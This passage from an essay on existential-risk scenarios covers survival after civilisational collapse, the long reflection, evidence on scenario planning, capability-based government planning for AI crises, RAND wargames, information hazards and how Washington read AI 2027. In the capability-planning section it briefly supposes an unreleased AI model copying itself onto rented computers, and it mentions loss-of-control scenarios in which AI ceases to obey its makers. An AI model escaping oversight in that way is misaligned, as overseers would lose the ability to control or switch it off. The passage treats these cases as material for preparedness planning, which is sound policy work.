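In each case, the survivors first live on stored food and other supplies. After a pandemic that killed half of humanity, the stocks would feed everyone for a year at most, and Rodriguez expects people to fight over them until perhaps 10 to 100 million people are left. She thinks the supplies could then last between a year and a decade or more, during which the survivors learn to farm, fish or hunt. Scattered bands would also have to find one another, because a lasting population needs roughly 100 to 1,000 people for genetic diversity.

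The step in which people learn to feed themselves is stronger than it first looks. European explorers did starve in places where local people lived well, because the explorers lacked knowledge that the locals had built up over generations. But between 1 and 2 billion people already live by subsistence farming, and survivors would have books. Rodriguez looked in a popular survival handbook for the knowledge that would have saved the explorers and found almost all of it.

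She then asked how pessimistic someone would have to be to expect extinction. If 800,000 survivors live in 800 groups of 1,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them do is

0.99⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 1 in 3,000.

If each of 80 groups of 10,000 people has the same 99% chance of dying out, the chance of extinction is 45%. Rodriguez thought 90% was the most anyone should assume for groups of that size, which lowers the chance of extinction to about 1 in 5,000.

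These calculations assume that each group's fate is independent of the others'. Suppose there is instead a 10% chance of a worldwide condition that no group can survive, such as a disease that persists in animals. Even if each of the 80 groups still has a 90% chance of dying out overall, the chance of extinction rises to about 10%, which is 500 times higher. Rodriguez warned that her figures would be too low if the groups shared a cause of failure. Her main worries were that she had underestimated how often and how badly disasters would strike the survivors, and that groups might avoid one another for fear of disease. A single disaster could also kill everyone if the survivors all lived in one small area, such as part of Australia, but she thought this extremely unlikely. She called her work a first step and spent only about an hour on droughts and other natural shocks. Her best guess was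 that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

One reader thought she was far too gloomy about the pandemic, arguing that if half of humanity died, each survivor would have twice as much good farmland, fuel and stored food, and that the Black Death had not reduced food production per person. Another thought she was not gloomy enough, expecting workers in essential industries to stay at home and fearing that desperate people would hunt useful animals to extinction.

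Rodriguez thought survivors who could barely feed themselves would be unlikely to use weapons of mass destruction. The most important objection came from a reader, who replied that as they recovered, survivors might regain these weapons before they regained laws, treaties or a balance of power, and that billions of deaths would leave many people wanting revenge. A partial collapse, in which some armies kept working, could be more dangerous than a complete one. Rodriguez had deliberately left out later catastrophes and permanent stagnation, so her analysis is much stronger support for survival than for recovery.

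Survivors of a collapse could also rebuild technology without recovering good values. *Odds of recovering values after collapse* assigns a separate probability to each recovery. If technology has a 90% chance of recovering, and good values have a 70% chance of recovering with it, the chance of both is 63%. MacAskill expects people to be less trusting and cooperative after a catastrophe, and thinks today's level of democracy owes a lot to luck.

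*Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse*, a post from March 2026, reaches a less certain conclusion. Democracies might survive a nuclear winter unusually well, and Rodriguez expects farming to remain possible in Australia and New Zealand. The post also finds that democracy arose independently about four times among 74 civilisations listed by an AI model. It calls this weak evidence, and warns that even a temporary decline in values could become permanent if people built AGI during it.

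### Who would run the long reflection

In *The Precipice*, Ord hopes that humanity will first make itself safe and then pause to decide what to do with its future. He suggests that this long reflection might take centuries or more. MacAskill imagines 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years, a small part of a future that might last billions of years. During that time they would avoid irreversible choices, such as how to settle the stars.

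The first difficulty is reaching safety. Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, points out that ending the risk of nuclear war might take a world government, and that MacAskill's debaters might have enhanced their intelligence. But the reflection is supposed to decide whether to create a world government or alter human nature. The forum's entry on the *Long reflection* reasonably concludes that safety and open options often conflict, so it may be a mistake to treat them as separate stages.

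People would also have reasons to break the agreement. A group that expected to gain a galaxy by leaving first might not wait for the philosophers, and anyone who expected others to leave would have more reason to go too. Suppose 100 groups could launch a settlement mission, and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so in any century. The chance that nobody leaves would be about 90% over one century, but about 1 in 22,000 over 10,000 years. Stocker thinks only authoritarian institutions could prevent this, and asks why 500 generations should give up their interests for people so distant.

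The economist Robin Hanson thinks even this understates how much control the reflection would need. Hanson (2021), *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, criticises the whole proposal, and the forum thread *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* quotes its main arguments. He argues that many small choices by different people add up, within decades, to changes that nobody could practically reverse. To prevent such changes for centuries, the authorities would have to supervise far more of life than they would to prevent a nuclear war. People would grow used to a static world and come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it, perhaps forever.

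Suppose the world has ten power blocs, and each independently has an 80% chance of wanting to end the reflection when the time comes. If all ten have to agree, the chance of ending it is about 11%. If six are enough, the chance is about 97%, but six blocs could also end the reflection early because they wanted to start settling space. A fixed end date would avoid giving each bloc a veto, though it would need a government willing to give up power on that date.

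The best reply in the thread is that the authorities could allow most changes that are hard to reverse, protect open debate, and ban only what can never be undone. Someone answered that, short of extinction, almost anything can be undone if people sacrifice enough, so somebody still has to decide how much sacrifice is too much. Another reader gave a good test case, asking whether governments would really spend a thousand years banning people from living past 120 while philosophers considered the matter, if scientists learned to stop ageing.

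Other defenders pointed out that most of human history was nearly static, and that people often resist change. One argued that even an endless reflection would be better than extinction or a future full of suffering. Another proposed only a pause of some decades on transformative AI. A disaster might lead governments to agree to this, they would be the obvious enforcers, and most of life could carry on. Stocker considered an even shorter version, in which an enormous computer finishes the moral reasoning within days. That would leave little time for anyone to defect, but people would have to build the computer first, and he doubts there is a single correct answer for it to find.

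### How the three hopes compare

The case for the long reflection weakened the most when its steps were written out. Nobody has convincingly explained who would enforce it for thousands of years or how it would end, and these problems are easy to miss when the idea is described simply as patience. The case for a shorter pause on a few decisions is much stronger.

Working through the steps made the hope more believable in the case of collapse. One of Rodriguez's readers had worried about such disasters partly because they were unprecedented and he could not clearly picture how they would unfold. Her analysis made him less worried about extinction, though not about permanent stagnation or a lasting dystopia.

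Thorstad's model mostly clarified where he and his critics disagree. The critics still expect the danger to end. The two sides differ over whether AI could hold every shared risk far below 1% per century, and over how much a future century is worth.

The three hopes also depend on one another. Survivors who rebuilt their civilisation would probably face the same dangerous technologies again. At a risk of 20% per century, humanity has a 64% chance of getting through two centuries of danger, but only a 41% chance of getting through two such periods. The long reflection can't begin until the danger is over. If AI police end the danger, they could also enforce the reflection, which would solve the problem of defection but make Hanson's fear of a regime that never ends much more realistic.

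## Whether scenarios change decisions, and what publishing them costs

One of Rodriguez's readers became less worried about extinction, but he didn't have to act on it. A government that takes a scenario seriously may have to spend money, pass a law or give somebody new powers. Scenario writers usually hope to prompt this kind of action, but there is little evidence on how often they succeed.

Anecdotes from businesses suggest that scenarios can change decisions. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* describes how senior managers at the delivery company UPS considered four scenarios, one of which, about a deregulated global market, led them to invest in shops. A 2001 study found that companies which used scenario planning grew faster and made higher profits. But strong companies may be more likely to have time for scenario planning, so the study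 can't show that it helped.

### What the experiments found

Most of the experiments used students, and their results conflict. Schoemaker's business students became less confident in their estimates after using scenarios. In 1996 Kuhn and Sniezek asked psychology students to forecast things like the world's population and Chicago's murder rate up to 50 years ahead, and those who read scenarios became more confident than those who didn't. Only Kuhn and Sniezek's study had a control group, though Schoemaker's students were working on questions they knew more about.

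*Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) tested 252 graduate management students. Scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently. It also improved decision quality, as rated by the students themselves, more than traditional planning tools did. *Overcoming strategic persistence* describes a business game that players could win only by changing strategy. Players who had imagined several futures were better at abandoning a strategy that had stopped working, although the effect depended on how well they had done before.

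Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, studied working experts in workshops with three American transport organizations that were planning for the next 30 years of freight. Company owners, executives and government planners took part, knowing the organizations would use their answers.

| Host | What the experts judged | After using several scenarios |
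|---|---|---|
| A state transport department | 16 investments | 55% of judgements changed, with no clear change in overall confidence |
| An ocean port | 15 investments | 69% of judgements changed, and average confidence went from 81.1% to 81.4% |
| A federal transport agency | How to invest in 13 types of infrastructure | The share choosing the least flexible option fell from 65% to 50% |

The researchers randomly assigned each expert to one scenario, keeping a similar mix of occupations in each group. Each group spent the morning on its own scenario and voted on which investments would be useful or wasteful in it. After lunch, the groups explained their votes to one another.

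Working on a single scenario noticeably affected experts' judgements. At the port, when experts changed their minds about an investment that their group had found useful, 63% of the changes were in its favour, compared with 47% of all changes. When the group had found it wasteful, 69% of the changes were against it, compared with 53% overall. Experts who had been certain at the start were about half as likely as average to change their minds.

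Without a control group, nobody knows how many answers would have changed without the scenarios. People who answer the same question twice in a week often give slightly different answers. The direction of the changes is better evidence, because the scenarios were assigned at random. But the experts' own votes also determined which investments counted as useful, so part of the result may only show that people were consistent.

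If the effect is real, it should worry anyone who publishes a single scenario. The experts moved towards whatever suited the scenario they had worked on that morning, even though it had been assigned at random. This fits the laboratory findings on imagined events. Seeing the other scenarios in the afternoon may have helped, since the experts at the federal agency then became more interested in flexible plans.

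Flexibility is probably useful when planning for existential risk, although people at the federal agency still chose the least flexible option half the time. We don't know whether anyone's decisions improved. Finding out whether a port had built the right things would take about 30 years, and by then many other causes would have affected the result.

### From scenarios to government capabilities

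The reviewers at RAND wanted officials to treat forecasts of AGI the way military planners treat a possible crisis over Taiwan. The planners ask whether the crisis is plausible, how much damage it would do and whether they are ready, without first agreeing on its probability. Sarma and colleagues also wanted forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how soon AGI would arrive if the government invested more or reached an agreement with China.

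They named five gaps in the field:

- Independent teams have not systematically tested the most influential forecasting models.
- Forecasters make too few predictions about the next six to 24 months, which would show whose judgement to trust.
- Tests of AI go out of date faster than researchers can replace them.
- Nobody has a reliable model of how quickly new AI capabilities would change the economy.
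- Officials have no up-to-date indicators of sudden progress, partly because AI companies own the most useful data.

Filling these gaps would tell governments more about AI, but it might not make them act. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI has already passed professional examinations and beaten tests that were meant to last for years, but no single result has dramatically changed policy. They therefore recommend agreeing in advance on events that would make officials reassess their plans, such as AI doing more than half of AI research, but they advise against automatic responses. Avoiding automatic responses is sensible when nobody can foresee the details, but it also makes it easy for officials to reassess their plans and then do nothing.

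Another reason governments make so little use of scenarios, according to Mengesha, Collins and colleagues in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), is that "nothing aggregates them into statements of what government must be able to do". Suppose an unreleased AI model copies itself onto rented computers. Without estimating how likely this is, an official can ask who would notice, which agency would take charge, and what law would let that agency order the owner to switch the computers off.

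In the first of three stages, they collected 28 scenarios about four dangers: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. For each danger they chose three yes-or-no questions, such as whether anybody intended the harm, and looked for scenarios with different combinations of answers. They did this to keep one kind of story from dominating, as in an earlier set of American planning scenarios, where 12 of the 15 were about terrorism.

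They then listed 65 capabilities a government might need, each pairing an action with a target, such as containing an AI system already in use. For each scenario, raters judge whether a capability is relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it. They also score how much it would help and how much it would harm other people. The government then picks a rule for choosing among the capabilities, such as taking those that help in the most scenarios without doing serious harm, or only those that nothing else can replace.

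The team had time to rate only 13 of the 65, with at most two ratings each. It judged that governments would usually have to prepare 12 of the 13 in advance. Getting institutions to act and working jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly every rule, which suggests that a government could start on both before deciding how much risk to accept.

But the ranking changed when the team counted only capabilities that would decisively change the outcome. Getting institutions to act was decisive in 4% of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use was decisive in 32%. Because coordination helps a little in most crises but rarely ends one, a government that bought only the capabilities at the top of the first ranking might organize its response well and still be unable to stop the crisis.

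In some of the loss-of-control scenarios, a government needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once. If each had an independent 90% chance of working, the chance that all 12 worked would be about 28% (0.9¹²). Perfecting one capability would raise that chance only to 31%, so a government that improves its capabilities one at a time may see little benefit until it has improved nearly all of them.

These results are based on a small team's opinions, and Mengesha and colleagues say the ranking is tentative. A complete rating would require judging 1,820 scenario-capability pairs. The ranking also depends on which scenarios are chosen, since each one counts equally. Even so, some of their advice is easy enough to follow now, such as deciding which institution would lead the response to each type of crisis.

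### Two Moonshots

RAND's exercises require participants to make decisions. In the six runs of Two Moonshots that Predd and colleagues describe, participants, guided by a simulated national security adviser, advised the American president. They first learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion on achieving AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had reached what it called AGI and asked the government for direct support.

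Participants realized they couldn't advise the president without judging technical claims, including whether the company really had AGI. They wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly. They also discussed what was holding companies back, and often recommended more investment and looser energy regulation. Some of their ideas involved giving companies access to classified data.

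Their recommendations depended heavily on what they feared. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to slow China down or speed America up, while those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China. People who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

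The exercise was good at showing officials what they would need to know. It is much weaker evidence that scenarios change minds, because participants may have already had these fears. Girven writes that each run of the exercises adds data on how people reason under deep uncertainty. That data would be more useful if participants also recorded their recommendations before and after playing. RAND has many opportunities to try this. Shenk and colleagues had 119 participants in ten runs of Viral Uplift, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* reports hundreds of simulations in all.

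### Information hazards

Bostrom defined an information hazard in 2011 as a risk from the actual or possible spread of true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it. The information can be precise instructions or a general idea, such as the discovery that a certain kind of attack is possible. Even a fact that anyone can look up may become more dangerous if a writer draws attention to it.

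A scenario is fiction, but it can contain true and dangerous information. To convince sceptics, a writer has to explain how each step would work, and the most convincing explanation may also be the most useful to an attacker. In one online discussion, someone said they had kept several specific ideas about how the world could end private for fear of making them more likely. They wondered when the benefits of persuading people would outweigh that danger.

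Someone replied that powerful governments and companies had probably thought of the same ideas already, and that 99.9999999% of readers couldn't carry them out. Applied to the world's population, that invented figure would still leave about eight people who could. The risk depends mainly on whether any of those eight would learn something new. The same person argued that public concern could lead to protective laws. That is a real benefit, but legislators rarely need published instructions for dangerous work in order to ban it.

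Writers are also bad at deciding alone whether a scenario is safe to publish. Suppose 20 people know something that is too dangerous to publish, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe. The chance that at least one publishes it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Bostrom and two colleagues have called this the unilateralist's curse. A writer who is unsure should therefore ask a few careful people who know the subject, and give a lot of weight to any objection.

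Most scenarios can leave out the dangerous details. Viral Uplift begins with the accidental release of a virus that AI helped to create, and officials can practise their response without knowing how anyone made it. Mengesha and colleagues took their scenarios from published sources and described what governments should do, not how to carry out an attack. Their list could still reveal where governments are weak. They decided that publishing was worth the risk because an enemy could work out the same weaknesses anyway, and because allied governments can share a list that contains no secret intelligence.

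Dangerous details are harder to leave out of a scenario when they are the ones in dispute. If a sceptic doubts that a certain kind of weapon could work, a scenario that omits the details of the weapon won't persuade them. The writer might do better to show those details privately to a few experts the sceptic trusts, and publish only the experts' verdict.

### Secret plans look like no plans

Hilton found few long-term plans in 2020, possibly because organizations were keeping them private. Suppose half of the organizations working on a risk have a good plan, and 90% of those keep it secret. The chance that an organization has a good plan if it has published nothing is then 47% (0.45 out of 0.95), down from 50%, so a lack of published plans is weak evidence that nobody is planning.

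But outsiders can't do much with that 47%. Donors can't compare plans they haven't seen, new researchers can't tell which problems others have already solved, and officials may conclude that the field has nothing to offer them. Bad plans also escape criticism when they are kept secret. Critics found the unexplained phone calls and the "dry tinder" in Plan A because it was public.

Organizations could publish most of a plan, including its goal, its main assumptions and who is responsible for each part, without revealing anything dangerous. For the rest, they could let an outsider read the full version and report on it. METR did something similar when it assessed Anthropic's progress from internal evidence that the public couldn't see. Readers then have to trust the outsider, but they learn more than they would if the organization said nothing about the rest.

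### How Washington read *AI 2027*

Some information causes harm because readers draw the wrong conclusion from it. Critics worried that *AI 2027* would encourage the AI race it warned about, even though it contains no instructions for making a weapon.

In May 2025 Kokotajlo discussed the scenario with Douthat, a New York Times columnist, in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025). Six days later Douthat published *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies* (2025), an interview with the American vice president, who said he had read Kokotajlo's paper. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans might then find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

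Readers of the scenario disagreed about whether this was a failure. One argued that the thriller plot about China had drowned out the safety warning, which only people who already cared about AI safety would notice. Another pointed out that Washington had seen China as its main rival for more than a decade, and thought the vice president's willingness even to consider a pause was an excellent result for any piece of writing.

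The second reader is right that Vance's worry about China can be explained without *AI 2027*. But the interview doesn't show that the scenario made him more open to a pause, since nobody had asked him the same question before he read it.

Vance's answer leaves out an important part of *AI 2027*. He feared an AI that China controlled, but in both of the scenario's endings, China's most advanced AI doesn't share its makers' goals. If China would also lose control of its AI, China building it before America would be a disaster for both countries.

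This reading comes partly from the story. In its hopeful ending, America slows down, makes its AI safe and still stays ahead because it has far more computing power than China. One critic complained that this makes safety and American victory look like the same goal. A reader could reasonably conclude that America needs a large lead before it can be careful, and so should hurry to get one.

Kokotajlo and colleagues told a story about a race without recommending a policy, so politicians had to work out their own. Plan A later offered them a policy based on an agreement with China.

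Kokotajlo's *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (2026), given to a Senate subcommittee, also began with a different rivalry, between two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, racing to automate AI research. He guessed that there was about a 50% chance of such automation by the end of 2028, and said that people would then be like the board of directors of a company staffed entirely by AIs. This framing is harder to hear as advice to beat China. The scenarios probably helped him get a hearing from powerful people, but such access is not yet a change in policy.

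### Can predicting a race start one?

Forecasts can affect what they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation about how quickly computer chips were improving. It became a target for the whole industry, because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep up. In the same way, a forecast that AGI will arrive soon can attract money and talent that make AGI arrive sooner, though the forecast can also help safety researchers and regulators prepare.

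A simple model shows when predicting a race would cause one. Suppose two countries each get 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. If *q* is the chance that the other country races, then

holding back = 3(1 − *q*)
racing = 2(1 − *q*) + *q* = 2 − *q*.

Holding back is better if *q* is below 50%. A convincing story that raised both governments' estimates of *q* from 40% to 60% could therefore start a race that neither wanted. But if racing alone were worth 4, as in the earlier example about inspections, each country would race whatever it expected the other to do, and the story would make no difference.

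Suppose readers also believe that any race ends with an AI that nobody controls, an outcome worth −10 to both countries. Racing is then worth −10 whatever the other side does, and holding back is better unless the other side is certain to race. A government that believes the whole warning therefore has a strong reason to seek an agreement, while one that believes only the part about its rival has a reason to race faster.

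Writers can't avoid this problem by being vague. An official who is warned that AI will be the most powerful technology in history may well decide that their own country should build it first. If Ngo is right that the AI safety movement sped AI up, vague warnings may be part of the reason, since much of the movement's early writing made general arguments that mentioned no dates or countries. Misreadings of a vague warning are also harder to correct. *AI 2027* can be misread as advice to beat China, but it describes China's AI ceasing to obey China, which helps correct that misreading, although a busy official may never read that far.

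RAND could use its exercises to find out which kind of warning readers misunderstand more. It could randomly assign each group to read a detailed scenario about a race with China, the same scenario with a second American company as the rival, or a short general warning. If the groups that read about China were much keener to speed up, scenario writers would have a good reason to choose rivals more carefully.
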